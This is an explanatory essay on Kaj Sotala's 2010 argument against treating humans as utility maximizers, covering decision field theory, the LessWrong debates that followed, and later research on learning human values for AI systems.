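# Kaj Sotala's warning against modelling humans as utility maximizers

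## The 2010 post and the theory of choice it proposed

Kaj Sotala, a Finnish writer and researcher on the risks of AI, posted the short essay *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* on 3 February 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog about human reasoning and artificial intelligence. People on the site often talked as if each person had a "utility function", and Sotala claims that this habit misleads them. The title borrows the phrase "considered harmful" from programmers, who use it to warn against a technique that works but invites mistakes. Sotala similarly grants that one can describe a person with a utility function, but worries about how doing so affects people's thinking.

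A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, so comparing the numbers shows which outcomes an agent prefers. When outcomes are uncertain, the comparison uses expected utility, the average of the utilities of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An action with a 30% chance of an outcome worth 10, and otherwise an outcome worth 0, has an expected utility of 3.

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences over gambles fit this picture exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

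- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in preference, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which of the two the agent prefers.

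The von Neumann-Morgenstern (VNM) theorem concerns agents that behave as if they were maximizing a number, and it does not require them to have that number in their heads.

A standard reason for caring about the axioms is the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off for certain. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a cent for each improvement. A trader can move them from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A, leaving them three cents poorer. When the trades are bets, this is usually called a Dutch book.

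One reason to apply the axioms to people was that LessWrong existed partly to help its readers reason better, and they could use the axioms as a standard for themselves. Another was that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder, wanted AI that would pursue what humanity wants. If such an AI runs on a utility function, it is natural to look for a human utility function for it to copy.

### What the post argues

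Sotala begins by conceding that one could, in principle, model a person's preferences with an "insanely complex utility function". But one could also model them in endlessly many other ways, so the existence of such a function doesn't settle which model to use. The choice should depend on which model is most useful and which has the fewest hidden assumptions that will mislead intuition.

By that test a utility function suits an AI that someone is designing. Designers want a machine to be predictable, to keep stable preferences and to resist Dutch books, and a utility function is a good way of specifying an agent with those properties. Humans do not have them, and Sotala concludes that the model is a bad one for humans. (Whether capable machines must end up with a utility function, wanted or not, became a separate dispute later.)

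The argument has a gap. Sotala names no LessWrong writer whom the model had led into a particular error, so the harm in the title remains a suspicion. The evidence in the post is of another sort, a list of things that utility theory leaves out, which Sotala quotes from the philosopher Tim van Gelder. Van Gelder was arguing in 1995 that the mind is better understood as a system changing through time than as a computer. Classical utility theory, in the quoted passage, describes optimal reasoning well and actual decisions badly. Psychologists and economists had relaxed its assumptions to fit the data better, but Van Gelder held that virtually all the repaired versions kept three faults:

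- They give no account of the motivations that make an object or outcome worth something to a person at a given time.
- They treat utilities as static, and so cannot explain well how and why they change, or why preferences are so often inconsistent.
- They have no serious account of deliberation, with its wavering and distress, and nothing to say about how the time spent deliberating relates to the choice.

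Van Gelder noticed that all of these concern time, and asked whether the trouble might lie in the idea of deciding by calculating expected utilities. The psychologists James Townsend and Jerome Busemeyer make a similar complaint, and in *Decision Making* they extend it to prospect theory, the best-known psychological rival to expected utility, because in that theory, too, a person only attaches weights and values to outcomes and compares the sums.

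An economist could fairly answer that the VNM theorem summarizes preferences and was never meant to explain where they come from or how people deliberate. But an economist who says this concedes most of Sotala's argument, because Sotala is criticizing people who mistake the summary for a description of the person.

### Decision field theory

The post's alternative is decision field theory, which Busemeyer and Townsend set out in *Decision Field Theory* (1993) as an account of choice under uncertainty. A person's attention moves between the possible consequences of each action, preference builds up as it moves, and the person acts when preference for one action reaches a threshold. Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend give the example of someone buying a car in *Multialternative Decision Field Theory* (2001). While the buyer thinks about quality, preference for the better-made car grows. When attention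 shifts to running costs, preference for the car that is cheaper to run grows instead. Attention may shift back and forth until preference for one car is strong enough or the dealer presses for an answer.

Sotala builds the theory up from classical utility theory in seven stages, each of which contains the one before it as a special case.

The first stage is the classical theory. There are two actions, A and B, and two possible states of the world, S1 and S2. A yields +200 utilons (a LessWrong term for units of utility) in S1 and −200 in S2, while B yields −500 in S1 and +500 in S2. If p is the probability of S1, the expected utility of A is 400p − 200 and that of B is 500 − 1000p, so A has the higher expected utility whenever p is above 0.5. At p = 0.6, A's expected utility is +40 and B's is −100, so a classical agent always picks A. The theory doesn't specify how long the agent takes to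 choose.

In stage two, the person's attention fluctuates. On one occasion they may think mainly of S1, where A beats B by 700 (+200 against −500), and on another of S2, where B beats A by 700. An action's momentary value, which psychologists call its valence, now varies between occasions, and so does the choice, although the payoffs stay the same.

In stage three the person takes more than one such look before acting. Each look adds to the running preference for A or for B, and the person takes the first action whose preference reaches the threshold. The threshold represents caution, so it is high for a difficult and important decision and low for a trivial one.

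A simplified random walk, which is not from the post or the psychologists' work, illustrates how much difference this makes. In the walk, attention falls on S1 60% of the time, and each look moves preference one step towards A or B. The steps are equal in size because the advantage is 700 in both states. The person chooses the first option to lead by the threshold number of steps.

| Threshold (net steps) | Chooses A, neutral start | Looks taken, on average | Chooses A, start one step towards B |
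|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1 | – |
| 3 | 77% | 8 | 61% |
| 5 | 88% | 19 | 82% |
| 10 | 98% | 48 | 97% |

Each look pushes preference towards A by an average of 0.6 × 700 − 0.4 × 700 = 140 utilons, which is exactly the gap between the expected utilities of +40 and −100. Expected utility therefore remains in the theory as the direction in which preference drifts. The classical picture omits that people stop before this drift has outweighed the swings from individual looks, and that looking for longer takes time.

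The table's last column covers stage four, in which past experience can bias the starting point. A one-step bias towards B lowers the probability of choosing A from 77% to 61% when the threshold is 3, but only from 88% to 82% when it is 5. Sotala concludes more generally that people under a short time limit tend to stay with the status quo, and that they are more likely to choose a better option when they take longer.

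Stage five adds order effects. In the earlier stages, early and late looks count equally. If a tenth of the accumulated preference instead fades with each new look, someone who considers S1 and then S2 ends at 0.9 × 700 − 700 = −70, a slight lean towards B. The opposite order produces a lean towards A. If the accumulated preference grows with each new look rather than fading, early impressions count for more.

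In stage six, a consequence carries little weight while the action that would cause it is unlikely, and more as the person gets closer to committing. Sotala reports that, according to research, this increase is steeper for punishments than for rewards. B, which has both the largest gain and the largest loss in the example, might therefore look attractive from a distance and frightening close up. Stage seven only adds h, the time taken to consider one pair of consequences. This lets the theory predict how long a decision takes, and as h approaches zero, preference changes almost continuously.

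Busemeyer and Townsend (1992), in *Fundamental derivations from decision field theory*, put the core of this process in one line:

P(t + h) = P(t) + [d − s·P(t)]·h + noise

P is the state of preference, positive for one option and negative for the other; d is the average push; and s is the rate at which P fades (or grows, if s is negative). The person acts when P reaches the threshold on either side. The model has five quantities to estimate from data: d, s, the threshold, the starting point and the amount of noise. Busemeyer and Townsend prove that a higher threshold makes the favoured option more likely to be chosen if the person starts neutral and the drift always points one way. The table's neutral-start column is a small example of that result.

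### Does deliberation work like this?

The theorem has an exception when the starting point is not neutral, which an earlier experiment had already found. In Busemeyer's (1985) *Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, six psychology students chose between a sure amount and a gamble over 15 daily sessions. The sure amount was a loss of 3 cents, nothing, or a gain of 3 cents. The gamble averaged zero, with a standard deviation of either 5 or 50 cents, and the students had to learn this from feedback. They had one, two or three seconds to answer, and lost 25 cents if they missed the deadline. The correct choice was the option with the higher average payoff, which meant taking the sure gain and rejecting the sure loss.

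With the mild gamble, students chose correctly more often when they had more time, going from 88.5% at one second to 92.0% at two and 93.7% at three. With the wild gamble, they did worse with more time, falling from 67.6% to 63.3% and then to 59.3%. All six students showed this pattern.

A utility function that ignores time cannot produce either trend. The second trend also counts against the simplest alternative, in which a person recalls as many past payoffs as the deadline allows and averages them, because a larger sample should always help. Busemeyer proposed that the students started with a bias towards a sure gain and away from a sure loss, which happened to be right in this task. When the gamble swings by 50 cents, remembered payoffs provide almost no information about a difference of 3 cents, so further thought mostly gives preference time to drift away from that first reaction. Similarly,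 in the simplified walk, a person who splits attention evenly and starts one step towards the correct answer reaches it 67% of the time with a threshold of 3, but only 60% with a threshold of 5.

Busemeyer came up with this explanation after the fact, then tested it with six new students, who could buy observations of a gamble before deciding. If the bias is tied to the sure payment, free observations should lower accuracy only when the sure payment varies and the gamble is noisy. When the sure payment varied, accuracy with free observations rose from 75% to 82% for the less noisy gamble and fell from 69% to 66% for the noisier one. When the sure payment stayed at zero, accuracy rose from 80% to 98% and from 71% to 85%, respectively. The prediction held, although the drop was three percentage points and two of the six students did not show it.

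Other evidence comes from choices among several options. Roe and colleagues start with a well-made car and a cheap one, then add a third that is slightly worse than the well-made car in every respect. Nobody has reason to buy the third car, yet experiments show that adding such an option makes people more likely to choose the one it resembles. In the theory, similar options compete most strongly, and an option that is clearly losing strengthens the preference for those similar to it. One can still write a utility function for such a buyer by letting the value of a car depend on which other cars are on offer. Sotala conceded from the start that this kind of complication was possible, and the example illustrates why that concession matters little in practice.

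The theory also fails to explain some choices. Busemeyer and Diederich (2002) accept in *Survey of decision field theory* that it rules out one kind of circular preference, in which someone picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each more than half the time. Researchers have occasionally reported such cases.

The general idea is still well supported sixteen years after the post. Krajbich (2026), in *The Drift Diffusion Model*, describes the simplest model of this kind, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold and determines a choice between two options. The model accurately accounts for choices and response times in perception, memory and preference, and recordings from the brains of monkeys show activity climbing noisily to a constant level just before a choice. Its extension to preferences began with decision field theory. Researchers still disagree about whether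 the threshold falls over time and whether accumulated evidence leaks away, and they understand choices among more than two options less well. Krajbich contrasts the model with economic theories that assume "stable, known preferences", a contrast Sotala also drew.

The starting bias has held up on larger samples. In *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, Chen and Krajbich (2018) gave 102 people 200 choices about dividing money with a stranger, such as 95 for themselves and 18 for the stranger, or 85 and 21. With only two seconds to answer, selfish people became more selfish and generous people more generous. This fits accumulation that starts tilted towards each person's usual choice. With a neutral start, haste should instead push everyone towards choosing the two options equally often.

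Economists also use the drift diffusion model. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) offers methods for estimating people's preferences from their response times as well as their choices, and *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) applies the idea to aligning AI. Without the response times, the drift diffusion model reduces to the logit model, a standard economic model in which people choose the option with higher utility more often, but not always. Choices alone may therefore be insufficient to distinguish the two models.

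### What Sotala admits

Sotala acknowledged having learned of decision field theory only two days earlier and being unable to vouch for it. He recommended it mainly as a more realistic way to start thinking about preferences. Later research has supported accumulation models, the family that includes decision field theory, more strongly than he had grounds to expect after two days.

A more serious limit is that the payoffs stay fixed. Attention may lead someone to underrate an outcome beforehand, but in the 1993 version the outcome has the same value whenever it arrives. "This we know to be untrue", Sotala writes, and guesses that a better theory may look very different from classical decision theory. The theory answers Van Gelder's complaint about deliberation well and explains some of the inconsistency in people's choices, but it doesn't explain why an outcome is worth +500 to anybody. Busemeyer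 and Diederich say that a single scale of utility underlies both the choices people make and the prices they name, even where the two conflict. The theory Sotala offers in place of utility functions therefore still contains one. The newer *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework* begins to loosen this assumption by dealing with preferences that shift through the act of choosing.

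Sotala's last and most damaging admission is that all seven stages might only be signs of a bounded agent, one without the computing power to work out its utilities precisely. Perhaps one could then still speak of a person's utility function, meaning whatever they would choose if the later stages collapsed back into the first. Some later research supports this reading. In the models that *Considering What We Know and What We Don't Know* describes, a person keeps sampling only while the expected benefits outweigh the disadvantages, so stopping early is sensible. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* goes further and argues that when a person's calculations are noisy, they maximize expected value by letting the other available options influence their choice.

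If human choices were classical ones distorted by haste, more time should make them look more classical. But Busemeyer's students chose worse with more time when a gamble's payoffs varied widely. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* also reports an experiment with viewing times of two to eight seconds, in which the other options influenced people's choices more when they had longer to look. Sotala does not try to refute the bounded-agent reading. He asks which approach gives more useful tools for talking about present-day humans, who have to decide before the calculation is finished.

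## The dispute on LessWrong, 2010 to 2014

Sotala had asked which model of a person is more useful, and some readers thought it was the utility function. In the comments on *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, mattnewport argued that a complicated model is only worth using if it predicts better than a simple one. Microeconomics predicts behaviour quite well by assuming that people do a reasonable job of pursuing fairly simple goals. Decision field theory is much more complicated, and mattnewport suspected that its successes came from rather artificial laboratory tests.

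When pressed for examples, mattnewport said that price ceilings cause shortages, price floors cause surpluses, and subsidies for buyers push prices up. Others disputed some of these claims. One cited survey evidence that about half of economists wanted to abolish the minimum wage, while the other half wanted to keep or raise it.

Even the sound predictions are weak evidence that individual people have utility functions. A shopper who picked at random from everything they could afford would also buy less bread, on average, after its price rose, because their money would buy less of it. A market forecast can therefore be correct without describing how any one buyer decides.

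Sotala conceded that thinking of people as having utility functions can be useful, and that the post should have said so. He only wanted people to remember that the model is a simplification suited to certain situations. Another commenter asked whether he was objecting to using utility functions to predict what people do or to describe what they value, which matters for deciding what an AI should do on their behalf. Sotala replied that he was mainly thinking about values, though "behavior is suspect as well". One reader then spent a minute looking for a defence of utility functions as models of human values, gave up, and resolved to write "preferences" or "something like a utility function" in future.

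This narrows the post's claim considerably. An economist can still use utility functions to forecast sales, as long as nobody treats them as a description of what buyers care about.

### A utility function for anything

A user called timtyler made a more radical objection, arguing that anything that acts can be turned into a utility maximizer with very little effort. The construction goes as follows.

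1. Take any model that turns an agent's perceptions into actions, and call it M.
2. Give M the agent's current perceptions and note which action it produces.
3. List every action open to the agent at that moment. Give M's action a utility of 1 and every other action a utility of 0.
4. Perform the action with the highest utility.

The wrapped model does exactly what M does, and it always picks the action with the highest utility. From this, timtyler concluded that a person's utility function need only be slightly more complex than the simplest model of that person, not "insanely complex" as Sotala had supposed.

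Decision field theory can serve as M. When the simplified random walk ends at A, the wrapper assigns A a utility of 1 and B a utility of 0. When it ends at B, the utilities are reversed. The payoffs are the same in both cases, and nobody could have known the utilities without running the walk first. Sotala made the same complaint about wrapping in general, saying that it adds no useful information and that the underlying model is still the interesting part.

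He also asked for a case where the wrapping helps. timtyler answered that a common framework lets people apply general theorems and compare different kinds of agent, such as a human and a machine. But the comparison gives the same result for every pair, because each agent scores 1 at every moment, even while making a ruinous mistake.

Other commenters objected that utilities belong to outcomes, whereas the wrapper attaches them to actions. An ordinary utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, so it also predicts choices between gambles that the agent has never faced. The wrapper cannot do this because it assigns its numbers after M has chosen.

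timtyler replied that agents control only their actions, and that "utility" simply means whatever an agent optimizes. But timtyler also admitted that the wrapper does not prove that people maximize *expected* utility, and that there was no equally neat demonstration of that. This gives up most of what was in dispute, since the VNM theorem is about expected utility.

The argument continued in other threads, and by October 2011 a critic was calling the result the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the marksman who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. A defender replied that such functions exist but nobody has to use them. Someone trying to help a person could consider every computable utility function, treat the simpler ones as more probable, and discard those that conflict with the person's behaviour. People mostly act for comprehensible purposes, so simple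 and informative functions should do better than sharpshooter ones. If a woman walks to the kitchen at seven every evening, "she wants dinner" is shorter than a list of her movements and also helps predict where she will go when the kitchen is closed.

This is a good reply, but it relies on the psychological assumption that people's purposes are few and simple enough to find. The critic thought that people want many things, which sometimes conflict, and that a model should reflect this. Researchers later ran into the same difficulty when they tried to infer preferences from behaviour.

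### Why nobody gets rich from money pumps

One of the first readers of Sotala's post wondered why, if people lack utility functions, nobody on LessWrong had got rich by making Dutch books against them. The reader suggested that most people ignore clever-looking bets because they suspect a trick.

Suspicion protects people from swindlers, but not from losses that involve no second party. When the question came up again in 2014, one commenter pointed out that people can Dutch-book themselves by making a series of decisions that take effort and leave them where they started. Another argued that such situations arise all the time, because every decision under uncertainty is a kind of bet. A sceptic questioned this, reasoning that if people are bad at reasoning about probability, as LessWrong generally believed, then either the environment in which they evolved did not constantly expose them to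 such losses or they evolved some defence other than consistency.

Foresight is one such defence. Suppose an agent has circular preferences among three goods and will give up one unit of X for 0.9 units of Y, one of Y for 0.9 of Z, and one of Z for 0.9 of X. A trader offers 0.95 units each time. Each trade looks attractive, but after three of them the agent has only 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857 units of X. An agent that looks three trades ahead sees this loss and refuses to go round the circle, even though its preferences are still circular.

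The shortage of people who get rich by money-pumping others is therefore weak evidence that people have utility functions. The money pump is also a weaker reason to acquire one, because suspicion and foresight can prevent many of the losses even if a person's preferences stay inconsistent.

### The search for a hidden utility function

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit working on the risks of advanced AI, accepted that people's choices violate the VNM axioms. In *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* (2012) he asked whether some part of the brain might still contain a utility function. He drew on a chapter by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, in which three systems place values on a person's options:

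- The model-based system learns how the world works and searches for the action with the best consequences.
- The model-free system remembers which actions have paid off. If an animal has learned to press a lever for cheese and someone then poisons the cheese, this system still favours pressing the lever.
- The Pavlovian system produces built-in reactions, such as approaching food. Animals approach it even when an experimenter has arranged for the food to retreat as they come closer.

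Muehlhauser thought people might, on reflection, disown the model-free and Pavlovian systems and keep the model-based one. If the model-based system's values turned out to be coherent, they could help with Yudkowsky's plan for an AI that works out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. Muehlhauser's idea resembles the bounded-agent reading that Sotala had already considered.

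LessWrong's *Utility Extraction* explains that Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen had earlier treated inconsistent choices as random deviations from a "true" utility function. Muehlhauser and Louie Helm suggested that the systems other than the model-based one might cause the deviations. The difference matters because systematic errors, unlike random ones, do not average out over many choices.

Muehlhauser admitted that nobody knew how the three systems combine to produce a choice, or whether the model-based system uses anything like a coherent utility function. Yudkowsky was suspicious of the idea because it would make the problem much easier. He imagined someone discovering afterwards that love and friendship "were actually in the other two". Another commenter observed that natural selection had acted only on the combined output of the systems, so there was no reason to trust any one of them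 alone. A third worried about building a world that people want today but would not enjoy later, since much of their enjoyment may come from the systems that do no planning. These objections are strong because Muehlhauser's proposal requires a system that is coherent and also contains what people care about.

*We Don't Have a Utility Function* (2013) is more pessimistic. It denies that people have a utility function in either of two senses, that their choices satisfy the VNM axioms or that they have an explicit function and try to maximize it. It also questions whether people have "terminal values", things they value for their own sake. Two years earlier, freedom from authority had felt like a terminal value to the post's author, who had since been argued out of that view.

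The example may not show a change in terminal values. When asked what had changed, the author mentioned, among other things, running a LessWrong meetup and finding that central decision-making works well. That is evidence about a means, so freedom from authority may never have been a terminal value. But if so, a person can be badly wrong about which of their values are terminal, and anyone who tries to write down their own utility function will have the same problem.

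### Yuan's case and the theorem

In *Against utility functions* (2014), Qiaochu Yuan described two ways that utility functions mislead people, though Sotala had not named anyone who had been misled. Some people think they know their utility function and say bizarre things about what they, or everyone, should do. Worse, some go on to do bizarre things, which Yuan hoped was uncommon. Yuan asked people to stop talking about utility functions in human ethics, and remarked that Yudkowsky had introduced them in his founding essays to explain AI. A commenter disagreed because Yudkowsky had also presented decision theory in those essays as an ideal for people.

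When a reader asked for actual examples, the only one anyone gave was the comment that had prompted the post. That comment was about utilitarianism, the view that people should maximize total well-being, and did not mention utility functions.

"Pascal's mugging" is a better candidate for an example of the harm. A stranger demands five dollars and promises something so enormous in return that paying has the higher expected utility, even if the chance of getting it is one in a billion. Yudkowsky had written that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay. A commenter complained that nobody had explained when it is rational to abandon the calculation, and found it odd to worry about Dutch books when any stranger could take all your money by promising enough. But the person here ignores the calculation and keeps the five dollars, and four years after Sotala's post the harm was still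 mostly a suspicion.

The main reply to Yuan was that a utility function is more than a metaphor, because any consistent set of preferences that respects probability must have the structure of one. Yuan answered that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem tacitly assumes that an agent knows its probabilities and utilities exactly, can calculate them in time to act, and makes one plan at the start for its whole life.

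Defenders replied that the first two are assumptions about an agent that calculates with an explicit utility function, and the theorem does not require that calculation. On the third, they said that planning as you go is mathematically equivalent to choosing one complete plan that specifies what to do after every possible discovery. They are right about the mathematics, although one of them conceded that the number of plans could be enormous. Someone who faces ten yes-or-no decisions, and learns one yes-or-no fact between each decision and the next, could be in any of 1,023 situations when deciding. That allows 2^1023 complete plans, or roughly 1 followed by 308 zeros. Yuan's objection is therefore a good one against using the theorem to guide moral reasoning, which has to produce an action in time.

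The theorem also applies only to people whose preferences are consistent. One commenter noted that intelligent people violate the axioms in certain choices between gambles and stand by their choices even after being shown the violation. The commenter saw this as a fault in the axioms. Another suggested a weaker ideal, since people with incomplete preferences can still recognize some actions as worse than others, even if there isn't always a single best one. Researchers later pursued this possibility in formal work on dropping the completeness axiom.

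Yuan also questioned whether consistency is worth pursuing. Someone who is wrong about their utility function and becomes consistent may pursue the wrong thing more effectively, so inconsistency can be "a hedge against making extremely bad decisions".

### Which preferences are circular?

A commenter on Yuan's post asked what a violation of the axioms would look like in ordinary life. The commenter described a couple who undress, make love and get dressed again every evening, and asked whether they were victims of a Dutch book. The couple prefer being undressed to being dressed, then later prefer the reverse, and they spend time each evening returning to the state they started in.

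An earlier reply to the same puzzle had distinguished the couple from someone with circular preferences. If the couple had to pay a cent to undress and a cent to dress, they would finish two cents short and consider the evening worth it. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, all at the same time, would lose three cents to a money pump and enjoy nothing along the way.

The commenter accepted the distinction but struggled to find real examples of the second kind, because nearly every apparent circle in life involves preferring A at one time and B at another. For example, a man might want a relationship whenever he is single and want to be single whenever he is in one. He and the couple both switch back and forth, yet only he seems to be doing something wrong. The obvious difference is that he is unhappy. But calling him irrational for that reason means judging his preferences by how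 happy they make him, and people care about things besides happiness.

The commenter concluded that the VNM standard needs a prior goal. In the usual money-pump story this goal is unstated, because everyone assumes that the victim wants to keep their money. The owner of a betting office does want that, and should make sure that nobody can construct a Dutch book against the business. Most people have no single goal of this kind for their whole lives.

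Another commenter thought the man was failing by his own standards. In this commenter's view, he wants both intimacy and freedom all along and notices whichever one he lacks, just as someone whose feet are being stood on one at a time wants the person off whichever foot they are on. The commenter suggested that he might even take a pill to stop himself switching. A third commenter doubted this, because the pill would leave him either single forever or in his current relationship forever, and he might reasonably refuse both.

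The conclusion about prior goals goes slightly too far. Someone with all three preferences at once, who would also rather have three cents than not, loses by their own standards whatever else they want from life. But nobody can use the axioms to identify that loss without first deciding which options count as the same. The man's preferences look circular if being single in March and being single in October are the same option. If they are different options, he has wanted different things at different times, as the couple do. Deciding between these requires a view about what matters to him, which the axioms do not provide.

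In May 2014 a commenter described a case in which a person's preferences depend on the choice he makes. John Doe is indifferent between two colleges and flips a coin. At college A he would meet a man, fall in love and marry him, and at college B he would do the same with a woman. It makes little sense to ask which college better satisfies the romantic preferences he has when he flips the coin, because his love for either person would grow out of their life together. The commenter had noticed something similar in themselves that day. They had wanted to spend their life writing fiction, then designing educational games, then working on the philosophy of AI, depending on what they had just been reading or thinking about.

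The reply was that VNM preferences range over whole histories of the world, so an agent chooses a plan for the rest of time and ranks the lives that might follow. This removes the formal problem, since a utility function can give John's two possible lives the same number, but it does not settle whose ranking the function should represent. The John who flips the coin is indifferent, while the John who marries the man and the John who marries the woman would each probably rank his own life higher. All three could satisfy the four axioms. Another commenter suggested that people do have utility functions, but that these change over time. Each John would then have his own function, and there would still be no common scale on which to compare the two lives.

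## Learning values from inconsistent people, 2015 to 2026

Someone who mistook people for utility maximizers in 2010 might, at worst, have reasoned badly about their own life. The mistake matters more in value learning, the project of building AI systems that find out what people value and act on it. One standard technique, inverse reinforcement learning, searches for a reward function that would explain a record of someone's behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and the sum of those numbers serves as the utility. The search will return some function even if the person has none, and the system may then act on it.

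*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A system that assumes people choose what they value, apart from random slips, will infer that this person values smoking. It will also predict their behaviour well, so testing its predictions won't reveal the mistake.

### Sotala's definition of values

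Sotala returned to the subject as a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. In *Desiderata for a model of human values*, he listed eight properties that a definition of values would need for AI designers to use it. Sotala (2016) argued in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that utility functions do not provide such a definition, and then proposed one.

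People violate the axioms of utility theory, but Sotala thought this "far from being the most serious problem". A worse problem, in his view, is that a utility function treats preference as a black box: it represents which option someone picks but not why. That is enough for economic forecasts, but a system that has to act on people's values also needs the reasons behind their choices.

Modelling humans as utility maximizers misses inner conflict, among other things. In a psychological test called "Less Is More", a child points at one of two trays, one with five treats and one with two, and receives the other one. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five even though they understand the rule. Taken as a revealed preference, their choice means they prefer two treats to five. Sotala presumes that the children were unhappy with the result, although the researchers did not report how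 the children reacted.

Wanting and liking also depend on separate processes in the brain, and an intervention can suppress either one without the other. Sotala's intuition is that things people both want and like should count for more than things they only want, such as the object of a compulsion, but a record of choices does not distinguish the two kinds.

Sotala's remaining objections are that utility functions do not explain how values develop, a complaint Van Gelder also made, and do not show how values extend to new cases. American law, for example, once held that a landowner controlled everything above the land "to an indefinite extent, upwards". After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the decision. Anyone who knows why people want to control their land can see that a limit on height takes little from them and makes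 air travel possible. Even if a complete utility function would already have ranked a world with airliners overhead, a learner could not have found that ranking in landowners' behaviour, because few of them had ever had to make that choice.

Sotala's alternative comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent learns to collect rewards. Reward is what the agent receives immediately, and the value of a situation is the reward the agent can expect from there onward. Sotala suggests that people form concepts by grouping situations that lead to similar rewards. A person's values are then the concepts that cover situations in which they have been rewarded and that they have come to value for their own sake. The good or bad feeling attached to a concept stores at least part of its value.

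Feelings behave somewhat like this. Rats normally dislike very salty water, but like it when they are short of salt. Feelings also spread from an outcome to whatever leads to it. Someone who fears snakes may turn down trips to the zoo, and later grow anxious about any occasion on which a friend might suggest one. A reinforcement learning program passes value back from one state to the states before it in much the same way. Van Gelder's first complaint about utility theory was that it left payoffs unexplained. Decision field theory also left them unexplained, but Sotala has a hypothesis about where they come from.

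A value learner would use the theory roughly as follows:

1. Find out what the person finds rewarding, including food, the absence of pain, pleasant emotions and the approval of their moral intuitions.
2. Map the person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank outcomes.
3. For an unfamiliar outcome, estimate how much reward the person would get from living in it, and so how they would come to value it.
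4. Where values conflict, predict how the person would settle the matter after thinking about each side.
5. Judge the system's own plans by the same values. If the person would object to having their brain rewritten to make them easier to please, the system must not do it.

The fourth step may not have a single answer, because the order in which someone considers their dilemmas can affect which values they end up with. Sotala suggests that the system might then nudge the person towards whichever values are easiest to satisfy, provided that their present values allow it. This condition is a weak safeguard, because a system that has misread someone's values will also misjudge what they would agree to.

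Sotala acknowledges that his theory is not yet specific enough to make new predictions, and that it would not have predicted one known result, that less emotional people tend to give more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas. The theory also does not fully explain inner conflict, which was his first objection to utility functions. It can represent an addict's wish to quit as a bad feeling about being a drug user, but it does not explain why the addict takes the drug anyway. Sotala thinks explaining this would require separate mental modules for short-term and long-term reward. His decision to focus on liking also rests on conjecture.

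### Allowing for known biases

Evans and colleagues kept the utility function but stopped assuming that people are good at maximizing it. Their model allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the utility of an outcome by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. If k is 1 and the delay is in days, a person choosing 30 days ahead between $100 on one day and $110 the next values them at 3.23 and 3.44, and plans to wait for the $110. When the first day arrives, the values are 100 and 55, so the person takes the $100 instead.

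The system compares many possible agents, with different utilities, beliefs, degrees of impatience and amounts of random error, to find which best explain its observations. One test used three walks through a small town. The walker ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, taking a long route to the café that avoided passing a doughnut shop. A model without impatience implies that the walker prefers doughnuts and that the café trip was random error. Adding impatience gave a 59% probability that the walker prefers the café, since a detour makes sense for someone avoiding temptation.

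Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54% also thought that the walker preferred the café. The margin of error was seven percentage points, so this is barely distinguishable from an even split. The test also measures agreement with onlookers, who may be wrong about what a walker wants. In another experiment, the same walk fitted several accounts of what the walker wanted. When people did not know how much the walker knew, they mentioned a false belief or a simple preference more often than temptation. One wrote that the walker "did not know there was a closer location".

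### One behaviour, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that watching a person for longer need not remove this ambiguity. They divide a person into a reward function and a "planner", the process that turns the reward function into behaviour, mistakes included. An observer sees only the behaviour. For example, the observer might see the woman from the LessWrong dispute, who walks to the kitchen at seven every evening, go to a restaurant when the kitchen is closed.

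| Explanation | Reward for eating | Reward for going hungry | How she chooses | How an AI would try to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward R | +1 | −1 | Takes the action with the highest reward | Cook her dinner |
| Anti-rational, with reward −R | −1 | +1 | Takes the action with the lowest reward | Keep her away from food |
| No reward | 0 | 0 | Follows a habit: kitchen at seven, restaurant if it is closed | No reason to do anything |

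All three explanations predict the same behaviour. More data would not help, because the proof already assumes an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation. The possible harm is also large, because whatever policy the AI follows, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

The second explanation is absurd, but preferring simpler explanations does little to rule it out. Someone had offered that preference as a defence of utility functions on LessWrong in 2011. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing the sign of the reward and replacing "highest" with "lowest" turns the first explanation into the second, and this adds only a few symbols to the program, however complicated the person is.

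The third explanation is among the simplest. A program for any explanation must generate the woman's behaviour, and a program for the third has to do almost nothing else. The description "she does whatever someone who wanted dinner would do, but wants nothing" is enough, without a long list of movements. An explanation that gives her a reward of 1 for whatever she does, which is timtyler's wrapper again, is about as short.

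The result depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the right explanation has the shortest program, but they would have to know the right explanation first. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that any explanation people would accept is more complicated than these three, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases would have to include many such details.

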